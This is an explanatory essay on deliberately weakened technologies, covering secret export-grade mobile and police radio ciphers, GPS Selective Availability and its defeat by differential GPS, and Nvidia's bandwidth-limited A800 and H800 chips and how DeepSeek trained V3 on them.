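American software companies told customers about the 40-bit limit, but the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) kept the details of its weakened ciphers secret. The first of these was for GSM, the second-generation mobile phone standard, which encrypts calls between the phone and the nearest base station. In the early 1990s, Western European networks used a cipher called A5/1, and networks in many other countries received a weaker one, A5/2.

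Goldberg, who had won the 40-bit contest of 1997, broke A5/2 with David Wagner and Lucky Green in August 1999, the same month researchers published its design. One small part of the cipher controlled the rest and had only about 65,000 possible settings. An attacker who knew a little of the unencrypted traffic could try each one and solve equations to find the settings of the other parts.

In 2003 Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Nathan Keller showed that an attacker could find an A5/2 key from encrypted traffic alone, in less than a second on a personal computer. They also showed that A5/2 endangered people whose networks did not use it, because a GSM phone uses the same key for A5/1 and A5/2 and does not check that a base station is genuine. An attacker could pose as a base station, tell the phone to switch to A5/2, find the key and use it to decrypt calls that A5/1 had protected. The DROWN attack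 exploited the same kind of key sharing in 2016.

The GSM Association, which represents mobile operators, replied in 2003 that the work went further than earlier attacks but had limited practical implications. It later decided that new phones should no longer support A5/2 from July 2006, and the body that maintains the GSM specifications banned the cipher from new handsets in 2007. By then, designers had used modified versions of the A5 ciphers in satellite phones.

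### GEA-1 in mobile data

ETSI's cipher designers produced GEA-1 in 1998 for GPRS, which gave many people their first internet connection on a phone. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained the secret design from an anonymous source and found that its 64-bit key gives only 40 bits of protection (*Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, 2021).

GEA-1 uses its key to fill three registers, or short rows of bits, which generate the stream of bits that encrypts the message. Two of the registers hold 64 bits between them, which should allow almost 2^64 starting states, but the way the cipher fills them allows only 2^40. An attacker who knows 65 bits of the stream, which requires knowing about eight characters of the message, can search those states using a large table. As with Logjam, the attacker computes the table once and can reuse it against every later key.

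The weakness could in principle have been an accident, so the researchers built a million random variants of the cipher. None was close to being as weak. One of the researchers compared the odds of it happening by chance to picking all six numbers in the German lottery twice in a row. Amzaleg and Dinur, in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, also thought the designers had presumably hidden the weakness on purpose.

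ETSI's report on the design partly supports this. It states that GEA-1 had to be "generally exportable" and as strong as that allowed, but it does not specify a limit. It concludes that the cipher provided "an adequate level of security against eavesdropping". Beierle and colleagues point to a French decree of 1998 that allowed people to use and import encryption without authorisation if breaking it took no more than 2^40 trials. That limit matches GEA-1's effective strength, but the decree did not extend this exemption to exports, and it exempted ordinary mobile phones separately. In 2021 ETSI confirmed to the news site Motherboard that export regulations had limited the strength of GEA-1.

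ETSI developed a successor, GEA-2, about a year after GEA-1, when export controls had eased. Two researchers reconstructed much of GEA-1 in 2011 and broke it on stage in less than 15 minutes, but they did not publish the details. ETSI barred GEA-1 from phones in 2013, but according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021), the team found it in current Android phones and iPhones. The team thought the danger was small because most data now travelled over 4G networks and apps and websites added their own encryption. After the team reported its results, ETSI decided that phones should stop supporting GEA-2 as well.

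### TEA1 in police and industrial radios

A break in the third cipher could do more damage because of the traffic it protected. The cipher is part of Terrestrial Trunked Radio (TETRA), a standard for two-way radios that ETSI adopted in 1995. The vast majority of the world's police forces use TETRA, according to *All Cops Are Broadcasting*, a conference talk by Wetzels, Bokslag and Meijer (2023). Power companies, railways and pipeline operators also use it, to carry data and commands as well as speech. Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023) reports that more than 100 countries use TETRA in their critical infrastructure.

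The original standard had four secret ciphers. ETSI reserved TEA2 for European emergency services and designed TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere. TEA1 was for general use, mainly by industry, although some police and military forces outside Europe had it too. TEA4 was also for general use, but hardly anyone adopted it.

In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) describe how they extracted the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. They found that TEA1 immediately compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, which a standard laptop can search in less than a minute. The attacker only has to listen, so the radio's owner cannot detect the attack. The researchers, who work for the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, warned ETSI and others more than a year before they published their findings in July 2023.

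Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, defended TEA1 in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He objected to the word "backdoor" and said that "if it had 80 bits of entropy, it wouldn't be exportable". ETSI's cipher specialists had designed TEA1 with help from government authorities, and even the group in charge of the TETRA standard learned that the key had been shortened only when it received the finished cipher. Export authorities sometimes refused to let European companies sell radios with TEA3, so those companies' customers had to take TEA1. ETSI added that manufacturers knew about the shorter key and could have advised their customers. Murgatroyd thought users who needed high security should have added end-to-end encryption, which protects a message from one radio to another.

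He also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough to withstand a brute-force search 25 years earlier, which is hard to accept. The idle machines that Goldberg used in 1997 could have tried every 32-bit key in less than three minutes, and one of them could have done it alone in about 11 hours. TEA1 may be slower to test than the cipher Goldberg attacked, but not by enough to make the search hard for a government. TEA1 was protected in the 1990s because outsiders did not know how it worked.

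Murgatroyd argued that even an attacker who could read TETRA messages could not send false commands without a fake base station that could get past the system's authentication. The researchers disagreed. If they are right, someone who broke TEA1 could interfere with a power grid or a railway as well as spy on it.

ETSI published a revised standard in October 2022, and three new ciphers, TEA5 to TEA7, became available in early 2023. Existing radios remained vulnerable until their owners updated or replaced them.

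### Open and secret limits

The secret limits lasted much longer than the 40-bit limit before anyone broke them in public.

| Weakened version | Introduced | First public break | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit software (open limit) | 1992 | 1995 | Key-length rules largely ended in 2000; leftovers still in use in 2016 |
| A5/2 (secret design) | Early 1990s | 1999 | New phones, 2006–07 |
| GEA-1 (secret design) | 1998 | 2011; full analysis in 2021 | Barred from phones in 2013; still present in 2021 |
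| TEA1 (secret design) | 1995 | 2023 | Replacement ciphers from 2023 |

Users could plan around a limit they knew about. Anyone who knew that a browser used 40-bit keys could estimate what an attack would cost and decide whether the information was worth that much. Banks asked for exemptions and got them, and other users turned to foreign products or free software. A company that bought TEA1 radios could not make that judgement. Its radios were 256 times easier to break by brute force than an exported browser, although the advertised 80-bit keys implied that they were about a trillion times harder.

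Secrecy kept some attackers out, since a thief with a laptop could not search for TEA1 keys without knowing the cipher. Murgatroyd said that he knew of no attacks on TETRA, but conceded that an intelligence agency would not announce one. Meijer and colleagues argue that hostile states probably had the specification all along, because many manufacturers held copies that someone could steal. In that case, secrecy mainly hindered amateurs and independent researchers and did least to stop the attackers that police forces and power companies had most reason to fear.

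Secrecy also seems to have allowed weaker keys. Customers and the press complained constantly about 40-bit keys, which gave officials a reason not to go lower, but outsiders could not object to TETRA's 32-bit keys because they did not know about them. Meijer and colleagues found one of their most serious flaws in the published part of the TETRA standard, where anyone could have spotted it years before. They suspect that the secret ciphers had discouraged researchers from examining the rest of the system.

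Ordinary web users benefited less from openness. The export ciphers in TLS were never secret, but by 2015 few people running websites remembered they were there, and visitors could not see when an attacker had switched them on. Openness did make the problem easier to fix, because researchers could scan the whole internet for vulnerable servers and track repairs week by week.

When Murgatroyd gave his interview, ETSI planned to keep the new TETRA ciphers secret too, as governments had strongly recommended. Within months it reversed that plan and announced, in November 2023, that it would publish both the old and the new ciphers. The decision did not cover the optional end-to-end encryption that Murgatroyd had recommended for sensitive traffic, which is not part of ETSI's standard. In August 2025 Midnight Blue reported that one version of this encryption, which it had extracted from a radio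 made by the British company Sepura, reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits. The researchers could not establish who was using that version or whether those users knew about the reduction.

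## GPS Selective Availability

Selective Availability (SA) was an error that the United States deliberately added to civilian GPS signals. The Air Force ran the satellites, so the government could remove SA from a control room. Weak ciphers, by contrast, outlasted the export rules because the owner of each server or radio had to replace them separately. Military receivers had secret keys that cancelled the GPS error. Long before SA ended in 2000, civilians could cancel most of it too, often with help from other parts of the government.

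### How the error worked

A GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time the signal left. A receiver subtracts that time from the time of arrival and multiplies the result by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A signal that takes 0.07 seconds has travelled about 21,000 kilometres. With perfect clocks, distances from three satellites would fix a position. But receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of a millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by 300 metres, so a receiver needs a fourth satellite to work out how wrong its clock is.

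The main part of Selective Availability (SA), called dither, continually shifted the satellites' clocks by tiny amounts. The receiver has no check on those clocks, so a shift of 80 billionths of a second changes the distance it measures by 24 metres. A second part, called epsilon, put false information about the satellites' orbits into the broadcast.

The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study that Congress ordered, calculates how much SA reduced accuracy. SA typically caused an error of 24 metres in the measured distance to a satellite. The ionosphere, a layer of charged particles that delays the signal, contributed 7 metres, and four other sources contributed less than 4 metres each. Because independent errors partly cancel, the study combined them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gave 25.3 metres with SA and 8.1 metres without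 it. It doubled both figures to allow for the satellites' usual spread across the sky, and doubled them again to find the distance within which about 95% of positions should fall. The results were 101 metres with SA and 32.5 metres without it. The other accuracy figures below also use the 95% standard.

### From 500 metres to 100

The designers of GPS expected that, without any deliberate error, the civilian signal would be accurate to 100 metres and the encrypted military signal to 10. Tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller difference between the two, as the National Research Council recounts, and in the late 1970s the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to between 300 and 500 metres. The Pentagon settled on 500 metres, then announced on 28 June 1983 that civilians would get 100. It specified 21 metres for its own service. SA therefore gave civilians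 about the accuracy the designers had originally expected.

The Pentagon had planned for civilian use of GPS since 1973, and it announced the 100-metre figure two months before a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. Many histories nonetheless credit President Reagan with opening GPS to civilians after the shootdown. Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, found no directive that changed the policy. Reagan's public promise of civilian access did help its supporters in later arguments within the government.

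The Pentagon activated SA on 25 March 1990. Iraq invaded Kuwait less than five months later, and the United States sent troops to a desert with few landmarks. According to the U.S. Army's *GPS Goes to War*, the Army owned only 500 demonstration receivers at the start. The Pentagon bought more than 10,000 civilian receivers, by the National Research Council's count, and some soldiers bought their own. Only 3,000 of the 40,000 vehicles in the Army's VII Corps had a receiver when the ground war began.

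Civilian receivers had no keys, so SA would have misled the American troops who carried them. The government reduced the error to zero or nearly zero for the war. It could not do this for only one side or region, so any Iraqi with a receiver got the same improvement. It later restored the error, then removed it again at the start of the operation in Haiti in 1994. SA was meant for wartime, and the National Academy of Public Administration and National Research Council (1995), in a joint summary also called *The Global Positioning System*, described switching it off for military operations as an "anomalous situation".

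### Cancelling the error with differential GPS

Civilians who needed better accuracy could use differential GPS, which relies on a second receiver at a precisely surveyed point. A computer at this reference station calculates the true distance to each satellite, compares it with the distance the receiver measures, and broadcasts the difference.

Suppose a station on the coast is 21,000,000 metres from a satellite but measures 21,000,030. The error is 30 metres and growing by half a metre a second. The station broadcasts the error and its rate of growth. Ten seconds later, a ship 50 kilometres away measures its distance to the same satellite as 21,020,036 metres. The ship's receiver subtracts 35 metres, which is the original 30 plus 5 for the ten seconds that have passed, and gets 21,020,001. If the true distance is 21,020,000 metres, the correction has reduced the error from 36 metres to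 1. The receiver does the same for the other satellites and then calculates its position as usual.

An error in a satellite's clock changes every receiver's measured distance to that satellite by the same amount, so a correction calculated in one place works in another. The effect of false orbit data varies slightly with location, but the satellite is at almost the same angle from two nearby receivers, so a correction calculated at one also removes most of this error at the other. Continent-wide networks corrected the orbit data separately.

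Dither would have defeated differential GPS only if it had changed too fast for the corrections to keep up. If a station broadcasts both the size of the error and its rate of change, the correction becomes inaccurate only as that rate changes. Under SA, the rate typically changed by 4 millimetres per second squared, so a correction would be out by ½ × 0.004 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds, or 0.2 metres after ten seconds. The National Research Council calculated that without SA a correction would take 22 minutes to become that inaccurate. It also reported that the Pentagon had agreed to a maximum of 19 millimetres per second squared, at which a ten-second-old correction would still be out by less than a metre. Making the error larger would not have done much to defeat differential GPS either, because a station can measure an error of 300 metres as easily as one of 30.

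Differential GPS also removed most of the natural errors that the station and the user shared, such as the delay in the ionosphere. Commercial services routinely achieved an accuracy of about one metre, compared with the 21 metres that the Pentagon specified for its own receivers. People who got round the weakened version therefore had better accuracy than the full version provided, without breaking any military encryption.

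Correcting the signal was also cheap. In 1995 a basic receiver cost about $400, and one that could use corrections cost several hundred dollars more. Private correction services also charged a fee. But one station could serve any number of receivers within range.

### Two departments at odds

By 1995, companies were selling GPS corrections in most of the populated world. American government agencies were also building their own systems. The Coast Guard was setting up radio beacons for ships, and the Army Corps of Engineers, part of the Department of Defense, was working on the same kind of network. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), in which 24 ground stations would measure the errors and satellites would broadcast corrections to aircraft across the country.

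Weeden observes that the FAA, part of the Department of Transportation, was running a programme to undo another federal agency's. The Pentagon considered WAAS a threat to national security, and the two sides argued over how accurate it should be. SA also made WAAS more complex and expensive. The FAA had to send corrections so often that they took up room in the signal that it could have used for safety messages.

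SA was responsible for only part of the cost of these systems. Pilots also need a prompt warning when a satellite fails, and the National Research Council found that the FAA would have needed something like WAAS even without SA. The Coast Guard kept its beacons running after SA ended because ships in harbours needed accuracy of one to three metres. But taxpayers did pay for a more demanding correction system than an undegraded signal would have required.

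### What the error still achieved

The Pentagon knew about differential GPS but still thought Selective Availability (SA) was worth having. Its representatives told the National Research Council that an adversary would probably use the uncorrected signal, because using corrections took more effort and skill, and that American forces could jam or destroy local reference stations. The first argument has some force, because most people use a product as it comes, as they did with 40-bit browsers.

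The council's committee replied that any enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could also set up a reference station. Installing one took less than an hour, and it could send corrections in short, weak bursts that were hard to detect. An enemy could also use somebody else's corrections. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a RAND study for the White House, calculated that 13 modest transmitters could cover large parts of Northeast Asia, especially at night, when their signals travel further. Some stations might be in neutral countries, and attacking those would widen the war.

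Pace and colleagues also found that SA could be quite effective against a cruise missile with a conventional warhead aimed at a small, hardened target, such as a bunker, if the attacker had no corrections. It would make little difference to attacks on large or soft targets, such as ports and airfields, or to missiles carrying nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which do not need to land so close. GPS could make ballistic missiles such as the Scud 20 to 25% more accurate, but most of that gain was available even with SA on.

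SA therefore protected a few kinds of target from attackers who could guide a missile by satellite but had not obtained corrections. It is unknown whether SA ever spoiled a real attack, and it could not have done so in the Gulf War because it was turned off then.

Selective Availability (SA) had a much clearer effect on ordinary users without corrections. The National Academy of Public Administration and National Research Council noted that car navigation needed accuracy of 5 to 20 metres, which the civilian signal could not provide. Some telephone companies hesitated to set their clocks by GPS, partly because of SA. In aircraft, SA made it harder for receivers to detect a faulty satellite by comparing its signal with the others. The National Research Council reported that, with 21 satellites working, a receiver could make this check 81% of the time on one type of landing approach, compared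 with 91% if SA were off. SA mostly hurt people who were inconvenienced by 100-metre accuracy, but not enough to justify buying a better receiver.

### The reviews of 1995 and the decision of 1996

The National Research Council committee and a panel of the National Academy of Public Administration both recommended setting SA to zero immediately and deactivating it after three years. Until then, the president and the secretary of defense could restore it. Both groups put national security first, and the panel's chairman, James Schlesinger, was a former secretary of defense. They argued that SA had become a "mental crutch" that kept the military from developing a better defense, jamming satellite navigation signals in the war zone.

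American forces were not ready to jam the civilian signal. Most military receivers had to find that signal before they could lock on to the encrypted one, so jamming it could leave American troops without GPS too. The council's committee thought that the armed forces could train for these conditions in less than three years, and that manufacturers already had the technology for receivers that could find the encrypted signal directly.

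The Clinton administration accepted the general advice but not the timetable. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), published on 29 March, announced the administration's intention to end SA within a decade. From 2000, the president would decide each year whether to continue SA. The administration also told the Pentagon to develop ways of preventing hostile use of GPS without unduly disrupting civilian use.

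### Switching it off

SA ended with its first annual review. On 1 May 2000 President Clinton announced that it would stop that night, and it stopped a few minutes after midnight. In *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, the National Geodetic Survey and other agencies published readings from stations as far apart as Alaska, Kenya and Antarctica. All the stations recorded the change at the same time, over a minute or two.

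| GPS service | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Civilian, planned before June 1983 | 500 m |
| Civilian, specified with SA | 100 m |
| Military, specified | 21 m |
| Civilian signals, measured in Kentucky on 1 May 2000, with SA | 45.0 m |
| The same receiver on 3 May 2000, without SA | 6.3 m |
| Commercial differential GPS, 1995 | About 1 m |

The receiver in Kentucky was more accurate than most because it used two frequencies to correct for the ionosphere. Leick (2000), in *Letter from the Editor*, told readers of *GPS Solutions* to expect accuracy of about 20 metres from the civilian service. The 45-metre reading also suggests that SA had degraded accuracy less than the specification allowed.

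Users did not need to buy or adjust a receiver to benefit from the end of Selective Availability. The owner of a service can remove a restriction for all users at once, and so can the maker of an AI service that blocks part of a model's capability, such as Claude Fable 5. Either can restore the restriction just as quickly, which is why some GPS users remained uneasy.

### Why it ended early

Many observers had expected the Pentagon to keep SA until 2003 or 2004. *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000) gave several reasons for ending it. Civilians would benefit, threat assessments showed that ending it would have minimal effect on national security, and the military had demonstrated that it could deny GPS signals in a single region.

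Clinton did not mention differential GPS, but it is the best explanation for why SA was worth so little by then. The benefits to civilians were also growing. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than 4 million GPS users and projected that the market would double in three years. Both arguments for ending SA were already strong in 1995, when the Pentagon still wanted to keep it. The main military change after that was regional denial, which gave commanders an alternative to SA.

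Foreign systems may have affected when the United States ended SA. Russia's GLONASS satellites broadcast without a deliberate error, and in 1999 the European Union began its own system, Galileo. In July 2000, Aviation Today described theories that Clinton had acted to make Europeans reconsider Galileo, to influence international talks on radio frequencies, or to help Al Gore's presidential campaign. The magazine also suggested that the military's study might have shown that SA was no longer needed. This explanation fits Clinton's statement best, but a government trying to discourage a European rival would probably not have said so publicly.

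Weeden writes that American officials wanted GPS to be so good that other countries would have no reason to build a competitor, which would leave everyone dependent on a system that the American military controlled. The European Union went ahead with its own system, Galileo, anyway. Selective Availability had given Europeans one reason to distrust GPS, but they also wanted independence and a stronger space industry. American attempts to talk them out of Galileo increased support for it.

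### Regional denial as a replacement

Regional denial normally means jamming, which drowns out civilian signals in a chosen area while American forces use encrypted ones. It is much better targeted than SA because users outside the area keep their full accuracy. It can also stop an enemy who has differential corrections, which are useless without a signal to correct, and it can block signals from other countries' satellites.

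Selective jamming works only if civilian signals stay easy to jam and American military signals stay separate from them. The European Union planned to put Galileo's protected signal on the same frequencies as a new American military signal, which would have prevented the United States from jamming the first without also jamming the second. In 2001 the Pentagon wrote to European defence ministers to ask for their help, but they did not control Galileo. In 2004 the United States and the European Union agreed to move the European signal.

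They also agreed to make their civilian signals work together. Modern phones can use satellites from several systems, which gives faster and more accurate positions. But the civilian signals are close together in frequency, so one jammer can block them all. Weeden argues that the Pentagon had a reason not to strengthen civilian signals against attack, because it wanted to be able to deny GPS. American export controls on receivers that resist jamming have made protection harder still. By 2024, false satellite signals were affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia. Other countries' armed forces caused much of this, and the United States could not have prevented all of it. But civilians might have been better protected if the Pentagon had not wanted to keep their signals jammable.

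### Removing the switch

The satellites already in orbit could still add the error after May 2000. The government said it did not intend to use SA again, and kept it off after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But manufacturers could not be sure it would stay off. Aviation Today pointed out that makers of aircraft equipment would have to keep complicated software for correcting SA, and would struggle to test it now that no satellite was broadcasting the error.

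The Air Force planned to include SA in its next generation of satellites, GPS III. In March 2007 a new advisory board, also chaired by Schlesinger, argued against ever using it again. He told the board that he "cannot conceive any scenario in which SA has any credibility today", according to Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation* reported that the board also thought the plan was making other countries distrust GPS. The government had switched off the error in minutes, but it took more than seven years to give up the ability to restore it, deciding on 18 September 2007 to buy GPS III without SA.

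## The A800 and H800 chips

Chinese AI companies made up for degraded chips largely with software, much as civilian GPS users had made up for a degraded signal with extra equipment. For about a year from late 2022, these companies could legally buy processors that Nvidia made for China, first the A800 and then the H800. Nvidia had slowed the connections between these chips but kept almost all of their computing power for AI. The best evidence of the limit's effect comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained a leading model on H800s and published a detailed account of the work.

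### Why training depends on the links between chips

A single chip has neither the memory nor the speed to train a large model. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters. During training, the company stored about 12 bytes for each one, which held the parameter itself, its latest adjustment and running averages of earlier adjustments. That comes to about 8,000 gigabytes (GB). An H800 has 80 GB of memory, so storing all this requires about 100 chips. The calculations would have taken one chip 318 years, while 2,048 chips could finish them in about eight weeks.

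Chips that share a job have to exchange data, and how much they exchange depends on how the developer divides the work. With data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and reads different text, and the groups combine their adjustments to the model at the end of each step. With pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the chip with the next layers. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside every layer, so it needs very fast links for the chips to combine partial results repeatedly for each piece of text.

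Interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data, can limit training as much as the speed of the chips themselves, because a chip does nothing useful while it waits for data. In each of DeepSeek's servers, eight chips exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own fast connection. A slower network, InfiniBand, connects the servers.

### The October 2022 thresholds

On 26 August 2022 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 chip, and the forthcoming H100, to China or Russia. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly equalled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia therefore knew the outline of the coming rule before the government published it. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* reproduces Nvidia's disclosure of the requirement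 to investors.

In October the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, applied similar thresholds to all manufacturers. A company needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 GB a second or more, counting both directions, and also scored at least 4,800 for computing power. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit ones.

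The bureau planned to refuse most applications. It wanted to stop China from using advanced chips to design nuclear weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

Requiring both conditions made some sense. A chip that calculates quickly but exchanges data slowly ought to be poorly suited to supercomputers and large training runs, and it may have plenty of harmless uses. But the rule also let a manufacturer avoid the restrictions by lowering whichever of the two speeds mattered less to its customers.

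### What Nvidia cut

When the first restriction arrived, Nvidia had been expecting $400 million of sales in China in a single quarter, according to Fortune (2023). It responded within weeks with the A800. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronews (2022), the chip went into production in the third quarter of 2022, and a Chinese server maker was already offering it in a product previously advertised with the A100.

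Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit. Nvidia had to ensure this because the rule covered any chip that a user could program to reach 600 GB a second, even if the manufacturer sold it at a lower speed.

Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide for people who sell Lenovo's servers, lists NVLink speed as the only difference between the A100 and the A800. The most detailed description of the H800 comes from DeepSeek's engineers. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that Nvidia reduced the chip's NVLink speed from 900 GB a second to 400.

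| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Computing score (threshold 4,800) | NVLink speed (threshold 600 GB/s) | Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | About 990 trillion | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | About 990 trillion | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No |

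The computing figures for the H100 and H800 are calculated from a measurement by Zhao and colleagues, who found that V3's training ran at 432 trillion operations a second, or 43.73% of the H800's 16-bit maximum. The H800's computing score was thus more than three times the level at which the rule began to apply, and the chip was legal to export only because its NVLink was slower.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives a smaller reduction for the H800, from 600 GB a second to 400. Both figures can be right, because Nvidia also sold the H100 and H800 as plug-in cards with fewer links. A specification table from the distributor Integral System lists 600 GB a second for the H100 card and 400 for the H800 card.

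The same table shows that Nvidia also cut the speed of calculations on 64-bit numbers, from 24 trillion operations a second on the H100 card to 0.8 trillion on the H800 card. Scientists use 64-bit numbers to simulate physical systems, including nuclear explosions, but AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. The H800 was therefore much worse than the H100 for designing weapons but only a little worse for developing AI.

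### What DeepSeek built with the H800

DeepSeek published V3 and a technical report on it in December 2024 (DeepSeek, 2024). In the company's own tests, V3 beat other open-weight models and performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It trailed both on factual questions in English and was slightly behind Claude on software engineering.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million chip-hours. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it calculated a total cost of $5.576 million.

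This figure covers the chip time for one successful training run. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and, apparently, the cost of developing R1, the DeepSeek reasoning model from which V3 learned some of its skills. The assumed rent covers the hardware only for the hours of the final run, whereas a company that owns a cluster has to buy all of the hardware first. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network for 2,048 chips, not including the chips themselves, costs about $9 million, which is more than the whole stated cost of training.

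The number of chip-hours is more useful than the dollar cost for judging the US export limit, because it shows how much DeepSeek did with restricted chips.

### How DeepSeek coped with slower links

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and eight are selected for each token (a word or part of a word). One more expert handles every token. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are used for each token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 took 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. This design probably explains more of V3's low cost than anything DeepSeek did about the links between chips, and it would have saved as much calculation on an H100.

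But a mixture of experts requires much more communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips had to send tokens to their experts and back. This took about as long as the calculations. If the chips had waited for the data, they would have been idle about half the time.

DeepSeek's main answer was a scheduling method called DualPipe. While each chip calculates for one batch of text, it sends and receives data for another. The data takes just as long to travel, but the chip no longer has to wait for it. DualPipe keeps two copies of the model's parameters, which takes extra memory. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), other researchers have since found a way to remove the part of the method that requires two copies.

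DeepSeek also reduced the amount of data sent between servers. If a token's eight experts are in eight different servers, a chip has to send the token over InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The chip sends one copy to each of those servers, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips inside. This halves the InfiniBand traffic in the worst case. DeepSeek halved the outgoing data again by sending it as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, but kept 16 bits for the results sent back, which had to be more accurate.

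DeepSeek compensated for the slower NVLink partly with hardware, putting eight InfiniBand cards in each server, one for every chip.

Most of this engineering dealt with a bottleneck between servers that Nvidia's cut had not caused. InfiniBand, the slowest link in the cluster, carried 50 GB a second in each direction for each chip, while NVLink on the H800 still carried 200 GB a second each way, or about 160 in practice. A company with H100s and the same InfiniBand cards would have faced much the same bottleneck and could have used the same methods.

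The cut did force DeepSeek to give up tensor parallelism during training, because it was inefficient over the slower NVLink. DeepSeek relied instead on pipeline parallelism, which left the chips waiting for work for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step, according to timings by Zhao and colleagues. DeepSeek also had to assign 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to moving data. Freeing all 20 would have given each chip 18% more units for calculation, but an H100 would also have needed some of them to move data. DeepSeek did not train V3 on H100s for comparison, so the exact slowdown is unknown. These figures suggest that it was modest, although Nvidia had cut the speed of NVLink by more than half.

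Software helps less when a finished model answers questions. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a system connected by InfiniBand could produce at most 67 tokens a second for one user of V3, even if the calculations took no time. On a newer Nvidia system, which links 72 chips at 900 GB a second in each direction, the theoretical limit is about 1,200. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and developers generate many sample answers to train them, so slow links have become a greater handicap since V3. But the 2022 rule hardly addressed this, because an ordinary H100 server also links only eight chips at high speed.

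DeepSeek published its methods and released its communication software for anyone to use, so another company with H800s can copy most of the work for free, though it still needs engineers who can adapt the software to its own model.

### The rule of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) changed the thresholds a year after setting them. It dropped the test of interconnect speed, kept the computing score, now called total processing performance, and added a measure of the density of a chip's computing power. A chip that exceeded the limit on either measure needed a licence. The A800's score of 4,992 had always been above the old computing threshold, so the chip lost its exemption when the interconnect test was dropped.

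The bureau's reason, as quoted by Export Compliance Daily, was that chips below the 2022 thresholds "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". Lenovo withdrew its A800 products on 26 October 2023.

Nvidia lost most of its Chinese market for AI chips. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* reports that data-centre sales to China fell significantly in the quarter that ended in January 2024 because of the licensing requirements. China had once accounted for up to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but Fortune (2024) reported that its share had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage. Nvidia's total data-centre revenue still more than tripled that year, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had to allocate scarce chips fairly among customers. Because so many other buyers were waiting, Nvidia probably lost much less than the fall in Chinese sales suggests.

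### Two explanations for the failure

On one view, the limit failed because it restricted the wrong thing. The Congressional Research Service writes that Nvidia and AMD set their chips just below the thresholds while keeping them useful for AI development. The bureau largely conceded this when it explained the 2023 rule. DeepSeek's experience also supports this view, because it lost some efficiency but still trained a model that competed with the best American ones of the time. But DeepSeek is only one company, and it had unusually good engineers and designed its model around its hardware. A less skilled developer would have lost more efficiency to slow links, at least until DeepSeek released its software.

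Others blame timing, and argue that controls can work if they limit how many chips Chinese companies get. The Congressional Research Service reports criticism that the bureau has been slow to strengthen its rules and respond to workarounds. Rules take time to prepare, and Chinese companies that expect one can stockpile chips. Terms that China's competition regulator set in 2020 have also required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips. H800s sold before the rule changed in October 2023 kept working, and DeepSeek published V3 fourteen months after the change.

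There is good evidence that DeepSeek was short of chips. It designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 of them, eight times as many as it used for V3. Zhao and colleagues, who include DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, write that DeepSeek installed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints". They do not say which policies, though American export controls are the obvious candidate, or whether DeepSeek would have filled the network if it could. But the remark shows that the company still needed more hardware despite its clever software.

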